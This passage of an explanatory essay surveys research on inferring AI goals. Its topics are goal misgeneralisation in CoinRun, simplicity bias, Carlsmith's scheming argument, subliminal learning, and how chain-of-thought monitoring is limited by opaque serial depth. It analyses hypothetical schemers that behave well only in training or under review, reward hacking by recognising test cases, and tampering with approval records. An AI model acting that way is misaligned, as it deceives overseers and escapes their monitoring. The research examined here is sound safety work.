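They conjecture, but did not prove, that the right pair is more complex than these strange ones, mainly because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant information (the last digits of people's social security numbers) changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of their values would have to specify how much of each price came from the digits, but the policy contains only the price. People also disagree about what is rational, and some participants in another study changed their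 minds after hearing an argument.

Critics have attacked this part of the paper by comparing it with physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they too could construct a degenerate explanation, in which the universe starts as a void and the "laws" list everything that happens next. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. People may really work by planning towards goals, and if so, the right pair might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, even though it is very long. Armstrong accepted that the formal support for this half of his argument is much weaker.

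The argument about minus signs is harder to rebut. LeCun's proposed machine minimises a number called discomfort, and another engineer could build an equivalent machine that maximises a number called comfort. Neither program needs to be longer than the other. An observer who mistook the discomfort score for a reward would therefore get the machine's values exactly backwards, and favouring the simpler explanation would not reveal the mistake.

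The assumption that agents tend to get what they want rules out the backwards reading. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. Many existing methods rely on the assumption that people choose well apart from random errors, which fails when the errors are systematic. If a patient forgets a pill every weekend, someone using such a method may conclude that the patient prefers weekends without it.

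People often agree about each other's values, so they must share assumptions of this kind. These assumptions are part of the theory of other minds that Armstrong predicted in 2012 human teachers would apply to an AGI without good grounds. A machine's design could provide those grounds. An engineer who wrote the planner and knows that it still chooses the actions can take *p* as given. In the pharmacy example, knowing that the planner is rational leaves only the first pair in the table. That pair implies that the full order scores higher than the small one, but not whether the score depends on the patients or on the pharmacist's approval.

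### Access to the program

Steven Byrnes once asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of a human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, without a further function that turned the model into beliefs and preferences. Armstrong took up the question in a 2020 post, *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three levels of access to an agent:

- With **black-box access**, an observer can run the agent in any environment and learn its whole policy, but cannot open it.
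- With **white-box access**, the observer can also read the algorithm and see which parts feed into which.
- With **structured white-box access**, the parts also have correct labels, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a programmer can add steps whose results are never used. Armstrong thinks that choosing the simplest algorithm works very well here. Simplicity stops working as a guide when the observer already has the algorithm and needs to label which parts of it are values.

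Suppose the observer finds two modules that both receive observations and feed into a third, which outputs an action. The observer could label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", or swap the labels, and the diagram would fit equally well. The observer could also redraw the boundaries so that the first two modules only pass information along and the third, the "action selector", contains everything else. This description is simpler because it has fewer boundaries to specify, and it again describes the fixed-rule agent.

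More assumptions can exclude such readings. One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, so a module that changes with every observation probably doesn't represent preferences. For humans, the observer can also assume that a red face and shouting usually mean anger. Armstrong's post leaves open whether a few such assumptions would be enough or whether preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled to separate.

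One commenter suggested that a machine might learn to separate goals from skills without human help, because doing so makes descriptions shorter. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends between periods, the easiest way to describe the change is to say that each team now attacks the other goal and keeps its skills. Armstrong replied that humans find this separation easy because they already have a theory of mind, and that researchers should test whether other learners arrive at it too. Another commenter wondered whether preferences have to be a part of the program at all. They might instead be something that observers calculate from many parts of it, as a doctor calculates body mass index from height and weight.

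Goertzel's appeal to OpenCog looks stronger in these terms than an appeal to behaviour, because he and his team wrote both the labels and the code that used them. But it depends on that code continuing to determine the system's choices as the system learns. If learned habits determine those choices instead, a GoalNode could become one of Armstrong's conduits while keeping its label.

A developer who trains a neural network has white-box access, meaning they can inspect all the weights, but nobody has labelled what those weights represent. Much of modern interpretability research is a search for such labels. Someone who knows the network's architecture, down to every connection, may still have no grounds for calling any part of it the goal.

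### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

The planner–reward result assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. But developers have to judge a system from the situations they have tried, and its behaviour in others can surprise them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

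The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues something other than what its training rewarded. If the agent had run into obstacles, that would have been a failure of capability, which is usually less dangerous because an incompetent agent can do less harm.

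The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But on every training level, an agent that went right would have received the same reward as one that went for the coin. Moving the coin distinguished between the two. A new environment can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but it is difficult for a developer to know which feature to change.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. Their standard agent got the coin on 59.13 per cent of levels, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it on 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was behind the agent. These scores differ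 from those of Langosco and colleagues, but they are not directly comparable because the two studies used different baselines.

Varying the coin's position in training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in the test, and more variation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), then spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a little variation is not always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese, Langosco's team widened the region around the top right corner in which the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

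An agent may also learn very little from rare exceptions. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it there loses at most 0.1 per cent of its average reward, so roughly successful training can leave the fault in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training to minimise the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and what the agent gets. It proves that, in its formal setting, even approximate success on this measure rules out goal misgeneralisation, whereas approximate success on average reward does not. In its grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policy the theory prescribes.

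In their 2023 experiment, Armstrong and colleagues tried asking a person which goal was intended. Their program, ACE, explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward. It then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin on 71.70 per cent of levels. A version that pursued the average of both candidates, without asking anyone, reached 65.42 per cent. The method is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. It also relies on someone to identify the intended goal, although a single choice was enough here.

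Even Armstrong found it hard to describe the agents neutrally. The paper says the standard agent sometimes stays on the left because it is "too afraid" of the monsters, with a footnote that reads, "Please pardon the anthropomorphisation."

### Two goals in one agent

Another part of the CoinRun study tests whether an agent's goal can be inferred from its architecture. The agent has two components, an actor that chooses its moves and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. An engineer looking for the agent's values would probably look in the critic.

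Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. So the critic had not learned to value the coin either. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor guided by those estimates would have stayed there, but all 114 times the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

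The label "critic" would therefore have misled anyone who used it to predict the agent's behaviour. Someone who knew the design better would have had some warning, because the critic in this type of system helps to train the actor but does not choose the moves. But the researchers still had to run the trained system to find out that one component favoured the wall and the other a direction.

Agents also differ in which features they learn to pursue. Langosco's team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, but shape generally had more influence than colour on what those agents pursued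 afterwards. Both teams used convolutional networks. The particular shapes and colours may explain the difference, but even then, a forecast based on the network type alone would have been wrong about one of the experiments.

These agents' choices were nevertheless largely predictable. Brown and Young trained 108 agents on one goal, or on two goals in succession, and had each choose between the objects in 276 pairs, many of them unfamiliar. They scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Agents trained on a second goal also kept some of their preference for features of the first, so a developer who knew only the latest stage of training would have missed part of what the agents pursued.

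These were all small networks playing simple games. The results show that an agent can become competent under a correct reward without learning the intended goal, but not how often this happens in language models, whose training is far more varied.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

The CoinRun agent received accurate rewards, but people who judge an AI's work often misunderstand what it did, as they did when a simulated robot arm only appeared to have reached its target. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that developers model this misunderstanding and correct for it. If an evaluator praises the arm because they believe it has grasped a ball, the developer should treat the praise as evidence in favour of grasping the ball, not of hovering in front of it.

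Their model describes each piece of behaviour by features, such as "the ball is in the hand". Each feature has a value to the evaluator, which the developer does not know. The evaluator's score depends on the features they believe are present, and the true worth of the behaviour depends on the features it really has:

**score = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)**

**true worth = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value)**

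The developer uses the scores to work out the values, then uses the values to calculate the true worth. This works only if the developer knows what the evaluator believed.

In one of their examples, an evaluator rates pieces of code. The table below shows how strong the evaluator believes each feature is. The scores are invented here to complete the calculation.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
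|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Code E contains a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. Suppose first that the developer has only the scores for B, C, D and E. From these scores, the developer can infer that the evaluator values validity at 4, simplicity at 1 and a syntax error at −2. But the evaluator never believed that a vulnerability was present, so the scores don't determine what value the evaluator gives one. They are even consistent with an evaluator who likes vulnerabilities, and a system trained on that interpretation would learn to add them.

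Adding code A solves the problem. The evaluator notices the vulnerability in A and scores it 10 points below E, which looked otherwise identical. A vulnerability is therefore worth −10, so E, whose vulnerability the evaluator missed, is truly worth 4 − 10 = −6. The developer has corrected the evaluator's mistake without telling the evaluator about it.

In general, the ambiguity is the set of changes to the values that would keep every score the same but alter the true worth of some possible behaviour. Lang and Forré call a model complete when no such change exists. A model is complete if combinations of the evaluator's beliefs can reproduce the true features of everything the system might do. This condition allows the evaluator to be wrong sometimes, but every feature that matters has to appear in their beliefs at least sometimes. Prior knowledge about the values can also resolve ambiguity.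 In one example, a child has to rate three stories instead of four if their liking for scary stories is known to be the exact opposite of their liking for moral lessons.

The ambiguity can remain even when the developer knows exactly what the evaluator believes. Suppose the pharmacist who mistakes a printed apology for remorse scores a bad order −5, and a bad order with an apology −3. If the pharmacist infers remorse from every apology, the developer can learn from these scores only that the apology and the remorse together are worth 2 points, not whether an apology without remorse deserves −3 or −5. The developer could find out by having the pharmacist rate a bad order whose apology the pharmacist knows is automatic. A score of −5 would mean that the apology itself was worth nothing.

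This method partly answers Armstrong's 2012 complaint that human teachers would interpret an AGI through a human theory of mind, because it makes that theory part of the calculation. But it also assumes that the evaluator's score reflects their values and beliefs in a simple, additive way, which amounts to assuming the evaluator's planner. The developer must also know which features the evaluator thinks in, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of them.

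They therefore show that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model can. They suggest building one from a large AI model's internal representations, and imitating the evaluator's blind spots by prompting the AI to take the evaluator's point of view or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They had not tested this imitation, which they regard as the most precarious part of the proposal. If the AI notices a vulnerability that the evaluator missed, the method will treat the evaluator's approval as approval of the vulnerability.

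When the method works, it recovers the evaluator's values, which a developer can then use as a reward. But the CoinRun agent ran past the coin even though its reward was already correct.

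## 2018 to 2026: what can be predicted about a trained neural network

An engineer could have predicted that the CoinRun agent would learn to run right only by knowing which rule a network tends to learn when several fit its training. Modern neural networks have nothing like OpenCog's GoalNodes, so most arguments about what they will value now start from the training process.

### What a transformer's structure fixes

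Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that writes one token at a time. Suppose the pharmacy's system is a transformer and has just read "Insulin is low. Order". It passes these words through four kinds of component to choose the next token:

| Component | What the designers fix | What training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers | The vocabulary and the length of the lists | The numbers |
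| Attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to later ones | The direction of flow | Which earlier tokens affect which later ones |
| MLP blocks, small networks that process each token's numbers separately | Their size | What they compute |
| Output layer, which gives every possible next token a probability | The list of options | The probabilities |

Attention and MLP blocks alternate through many layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes how the program then adds the new token to the text and runs the whole network again. The program does not consult a stored goal at any stage. The layout allows attention to carry information about the patients who need insulin or about a note that a pharmacist will review the order. The output probabilities are the closest thing to a preference, but a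 high probability for "full" only predicts a full order and does not explain why the system would place one.

Models with the same architecture can also have different preferences. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained some copies of one small language model to favour dogs and others to favour bears. Someone who knew only the architecture could not have told which copy favoured which animal.

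### Why networks favour simple functions

The layout does affect which functions a network is likely to learn, where a function is a complete rule from inputs to outputs. A single artificial neuron is enough to show how. Suppose it decides whether to place an order from two yes-or-no inputs: *x* is 1 if stock is low, and *y* is 1 if a pharmacist will review the order. It orders when

**w₁x + w₂y + c > 0**

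If each of the three adjustable numbers can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Twelve of them never place an order and four always do. The other 11 each give a different rule, such as "order if stock is low". An engineer who picked a setting at random would therefore have a 16 in 27 chance of getting a rule that ignores both inputs. No setting produces three of the 16 conceivable rules, including "order if exactly one input is 1".

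Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that large networks have a much stronger bias of this kind. They applied a bound on the probability that random weights produce a function *f*:

**P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)**

Here *K(f)* approximates the length of the shortest description of the function, while *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, a function that takes 20 bits to describe has a probability of at most about one in a million, and one that takes 100 bits has a probability of at most about one in 10³⁰.

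The bound applies only if the procedure that turns weights into functions is simple and many settings of the weights give the same function. When it applies, it shows what form any bias will take but does not prove that a network is biased, so Valle Pérez and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them.

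They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions kept recurring, though almost certainly none would have appeared twice if all functions were equally probable. The common ones were all simple, meaning that their lists of 128 answers compressed well. A curve fitted to the counts implies that the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89 and that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

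But developers train networks rather than drawing their weights at random, usually with some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in many small steps that reduce the network's errors. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD has the same bias. They trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits on 10,000 images, stopping once it made no errors on them, and repeated this a million times from different random starting weights. Each time they recorded its answers on 100 new images, for which there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. They then estimated how often random weights would give each set, counting only weights that also fitted the training images.

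SGD and random sampling shared 913 sets of answers. These accounted for 97.70 per cent of the probability under SGD and 99.96 per cent under random sampling. In this experiment, SGD mostly produced the sets of answers that were common among the weights that fitted the data.

This gives some support to people who appeal to architecture, because the layout determines which functions are common before training starts. Changing the layout can also improve the bias. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, a component that summarises neighbouring parts of an image, to a network that classified pictures of clothing, the most accurate function they had found became more probable. However, these were small classifiers, and the researchers distinguished functions only by their answers on at most 100 test items, so two networks that counted as the same function could still disagree on other inputs.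 Extending the result to the values of a language model requires a lot of extrapolation.

### Why a simple rule may not be a friendly one

Suppose that during the neuron's training, pharmacists review orders exactly when stock is low. The neuron learns to order when both inputs are 1 and not to order when both are 0. Four of the 27 settings fit these examples:

- order if stock is low;
- order if a pharmacist will review;
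- order if either is true;
- order only if both are true.

Each rule has exactly one setting. On a night when stock is low and nobody will review the order, two of the rules place it and two do not. A count of the settings rules out a neuron that always orders or never orders, but it gives no reason to expect the rule that serves patients over the one that depends on review.

In a larger network the rules would probably not be equally simple, and the wrong one could be simpler. Moving right, for example, is arguably a simpler policy than finding a coin. A rule that served patients well in every situation would also have to cover outpatients and shortages at other hospitals, while a cruder rule might fit the same training records.

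Simplicity bias justifies some optimism. A system that places sensible orders every day except 14 March needs an extra condition that nothing in its training requires, so developers have reason to think such a system unlikely. Simplicity bias gives them less reason to dismiss concealment, because a system's goal could lead it to behave well under review without a separate exception for every occasion.

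### The counting argument for hidden goals

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether training might produce a "schemer", a system that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current training task, and judge that a good score now will help it get what it wants. One argument for expecting schemers counts the goals that would lead to a high score:

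1. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness, it has the same reason to score well for now.
3. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well.
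4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith gives little weight to this strict version, because SGD might favour one kind of system over another. Similarly, Bob may choose a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food, even if his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith is more persuaded by a "hazy" version, though he admits it is not especially principled: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

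He also doubts whether scheming would protect the schemer's goal, as the second step assumes. He imagines someone who spends a million years stacking bricks to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. They might end up caring about bricks, or preferring very different charities. Training similarly keeps adjusting a schemer's weights, and could change the goal that the scheming was meant to preserve.

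Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same kind of counting gives an absurd result for a network trained to add four-digit numbers. The network learned to add from 992 sums, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 sums get most of the others wrong, so counting functions would have predicted that the network would fail on new sums. Counting also gives the wrong prediction in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues. The networks trained with SGD got fewer than two of the 100 test images wrong on average, although more than half of the possible sets of answers get between 47 and 53 wrong and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong.

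Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, as does the share of possible minds that people could raise well.

They also object that the argument assumes a particular internal design, in which a "goal slot" is separate from the machinery that pursues whatever goal it holds. OpenCog, with its GoalNodes, comes fairly close to this. But machinery that can serve any goal takes a lot of resources, and networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable modules. Carlsmith himself thinks it quite likely that a trained network's goals will be "messy", meaning tangled up with its skills and habits. Some knowledge of how networks develop therefore weakens the counting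 argument, because a tangled system could not so easily swap one goal for another.

Commenters on the essay defended a corrected version of the argument, which counts settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. It might still favour schemers. One commenter suggested that a specification that leaves the goal to random leftover data could be shorter than one that names helpfulness. Another wondered what the counting adds once simplicity determines the weights.

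A small calculation shows when it matters. Suppose one friendly goal has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and each hidden goal takes ten more bits to specify, giving it a probability of 2⁻³⁰. A single hidden goal is then about a thousand times less likely than the friendly one, but 1,024 such goals are together exactly as likely:

**1,024 × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻²⁰**

The outcome depends on whether the number of hidden goals grows faster than each one's probability falls. In the digit classifiers, the probability of each bad function fell much faster than the number of bad functions grew, so the networks generalised. Neither side in this debate has comparable measurements for the goals of language models.

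The comparison with addition also has a weakness. Testing a network on new sums reveals whether it has only memorised old ones, but a capable schemer would also answer the new sums correctly as part of its plan. Good test results therefore refute the prediction about memorising but not the one about scheming. One participant pointed out that a little variation in training had largely fixed the fault in CoinRun, which would be surprising if wrong goals were so numerous that training could hardly avoid them. Others replied that the CoinRun agent was far too limited to scheme.

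There are some reasons to doubt that training will produce schemers. A deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, so if training favours short computations, it will favour honesty to some extent. Carlsmith also estimates that a schemer would save few parameters by having a simpler goal. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up about a millionth of the model. A capable model probably needs the concept anyway to understand its task, so using it as a goal would take even fewer extra parameters.

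*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) restates the general argument and makes its condition explicit: when there are many more Xs than Ys, expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Simplicity bias is reason enough to reject the strict version, which treats all the candidates as equally likely. It does not by itself support Belrose and Pope's estimate of the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously, perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, because the simplest function that scores well might not come from a friendly goal.

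### Motives that training cannot separate

The behavioural selection model approaches the problem without counting goals. It asks which patterns of thought would lead a system, during training, to do things that cause training to keep those patterns. Such patterns will probably still influence the system when people use it. The model describes three main candidates:

- A **fitness-seeker** wants reward, or continued influence, for its own sake.
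- A **schemer** wants continued influence because it will help with some other long-term goal.
- A **kludge** is a collection of narrower motives that happened to score well in training, such as pleasing the user.

In the pharmacy, the fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge could all win the same approval for the same thousand orders. Those approvals then give no basis for training to favour one over another, just as the pharmacists' records could not change the odds between a friendly system and a concealing one. Once the system works alone, the fitness-seeker might tamper with the record of its approvals, the schemer might try to control the hospital's accounts, and the kludge might keep its old habits even where they no longer make sense.

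In reward hacking, a system gets a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. A coherent desire for reward could produce this behaviour, and so could a narrow habit that worked in training. The difference matters to developers because a more capable system that desired reward would have reason to look for new ways of getting it, including manipulating people, while a narrow habit is less likely to lead to new strategies.

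The model gives developers a list of motives to consider, but they still need some knowledge of inductive bias to judge which is most likely. The model also leaves out changes after selection. A system might revise its aims by reflecting on them, or pick up new ones through memory and contact with other copies of itself. Culture changed human motives in a similar way, and natural selection among our distant ancestors does not explain all of them.

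### Subliminal learning

In one line of experiments, knowledge of where a model came from does help predict its preferences. Developers often train one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire preferences from data that has nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. As Tang and colleagues describe the design, it has four steps:

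1. Researchers train a teacher to prefer a particular animal.
2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers filter the sequences to remove any reference to the animal.
4. They train a student on what remains, then measure how often it names the animal when someone asks about its preferences.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model becomes more likely to name the animal the teacher tends to name. This happened when both came from the same starting model, but not when they had started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

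A simplified calculation shows why a shared start could have this effect. Let the teacher differ from the starting model by a small change *d* in its weights, and let *J* record how much each output depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is proportional to *JᵀJd*, and its overlap with the teacher's change is proportional to

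**d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0**

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the outputs are about. Suppose a model has two weights. Both affect the numbers it writes, and raising the second also makes it like owls. A teacher that has learned to like owls has a higher second weight. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights and copies its numbers will raise both weights, because either change brings its numbers closer to the teacher's, and so it will come to like owls a little. In a student that started from other weights, raising the second weight might have nothing to do with owls, so the calculation no longer guarantees anything.

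Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared start matters. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pre-training data, or both. They also trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows the proportion of students that named the animal with higher probability than every control did, and the typical increase among those students, in percentage points.

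| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Preferences transferred much more strongly and more often between models with a common origin, but they also transferred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. Only 14 per cent of the student models in these cross-family pairs exceeded every control. Among the OLMo models, sharing the pre-training text seemed to matter at least as much as sharing the starting weights.

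The training method also matters. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teachers and students from the same model when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) similarly reports that students from a separately trained model acquired the trait just as well. Its explanation is that separately trained models can still develop similar geometry in the part of the network that turns internal numbers into tokens, and a preference can pass through that geometry even if the models did not share a starting point.

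Two other experiments found weaker transfer between different models. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a trait passed it to a student through the scores it gave the student's answers. When the judge and student were different models, the judge's trait affected the scores of different answers and the transfer weakened. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports weaker transfer of animal and plant preferences across model families, but also an exception. Researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT and removed every mention of that name from its output. After training on 100,000 examples of this output, a Gemma model ranked GPT first when asked which model it was, so using a teacher from another family does not reliably prevent transfer.

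Suppose the hospital's supplier trains a new ordering system on records written by an old one, and someone later discovers that the old one favoured a certain manufacturer. If both systems came from the same starting model, the supplier has a specific reason to expect the new one to share the preference, even if the manufacturer never appears in the records and reading them reveals nothing. The supplier can then test for it. This is a small-scale example of the sort of prediction from a system's history that Armstrong had asked Goertzel for. It depends on knowing what the old system prefers, and most of the detailed evidence concerns small models and harmless preferences such as favourite animals.

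Even for these small models, knowing all the starting weights would not be enough to predict the size of the effect. Some versions of Pythia saved partway through pre-training were good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia, but 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. An auditor who understood how a preference was transferred in one model could therefore be wrong about another.

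### Where a model's reasoning has to appear

The transformer's architecture supports a firmer prediction about how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything down. Information passes through a fixed number of layers in each run of the network, so to continue a longer chain of reasoning, the model has to write a token and read it back in the next run. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and people can monitor it.

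Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the limit by opaque serial depth, their term for the longest sequence of simple operations that a system can perform between points where people can read its reasoning. Operations that can happen at the same time do not add to the depth. For example, adding up 1,000 numbers in pairs takes only ten rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. They calculate an upper bound of 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high.

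Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer, using a slightly different definition:

**depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)**

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token, and *S* is the number of tokens in the text. With 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling *d* adds only 240. But if the model passed its internal numbers straight into the next run instead of writing words, 1,000 such steps would have a depth of nearly five million. An engineer can calculate this before training begins, but can rarely work out anything about the model's values that early.

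The argument shows that long reasoning must pass through the chain of thought, but not that people will understand it. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as readable if the model first learned to produce its tokens by imitating human text or similar material, even if later training has made the text hard to follow. They note that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than its predecessors. Greater depth may be part of the reason, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

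Limited depth could still help the hospital, because a pharmacy system working out an elaborate plan to buy up a region's medicine might need to write some of the plan down, and a monitor could then stop the order. But a preference doesn't have to involve a plan like that. The neuron that ordered only when a pharmacist would review the order did so in a single step, and a large network could learn the same habit in training and act on it without writing anything about it.

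## 2022 to 2026: when attributing goals to a machine is a mistake

Nobody needs to mention goals to describe a neuron that orders only when a pharmacist will review the order, but they are harder to avoid when describing a chatbot that produces sentences like "I want to help". After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Armstrong and Goertzel's question about OpenCog became a question about AI in general: when is it a mistake to say that a machine wants or believes something? The answer matters to the hospital because people use these words to predict what a system will do. If the pharmacy's system wants patients to have insulin, we should expect it to look for another supplier when the usual one runs out, but if it has only learned a pattern of orders, it may keep ordering from the same one.

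### McDermott's warning

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had raised a similar problem in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he was supposed to show, and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. He suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it implemented some part of understanding.

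Suppose the programmers of an OpenCog-style pharmacy system rename its "patients supplied" node G0034. To justify calling it a goal, they would then have to show that changing its weight changes the orders, and that a higher weight leads to orders that serve patients better, even when these cost more or annoy the pharmacist. If changing the weight made no difference, G0034 would be an unused entry. If it changed the orders in ways unrelated to patients, G0034 would be some other setting, such as a spending limit. Renaming and testing the CoinRun agent's "critic" in the same way would also have helped, because its name suggests that it holds the agent's values, but the agent ran straight past the place the critic rated most highly.

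### Shanahan's case for caution

Chatbots made the public prone to a mistake that McDermott had seen among programmers. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people tend to assume there is a mind behind fluent, responsive language because, for most of history, such language came almost entirely from humans. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that people should resist this tendency by repeatedly reminding themselves how the systems work.

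A bare language model only continues a piece of text. It will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first answer is about the real world and the second is about a novel, but the model performs the same operation in both cases. Shanahan concluded that knowing which words usually follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing a fact that those words state, because "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state one.

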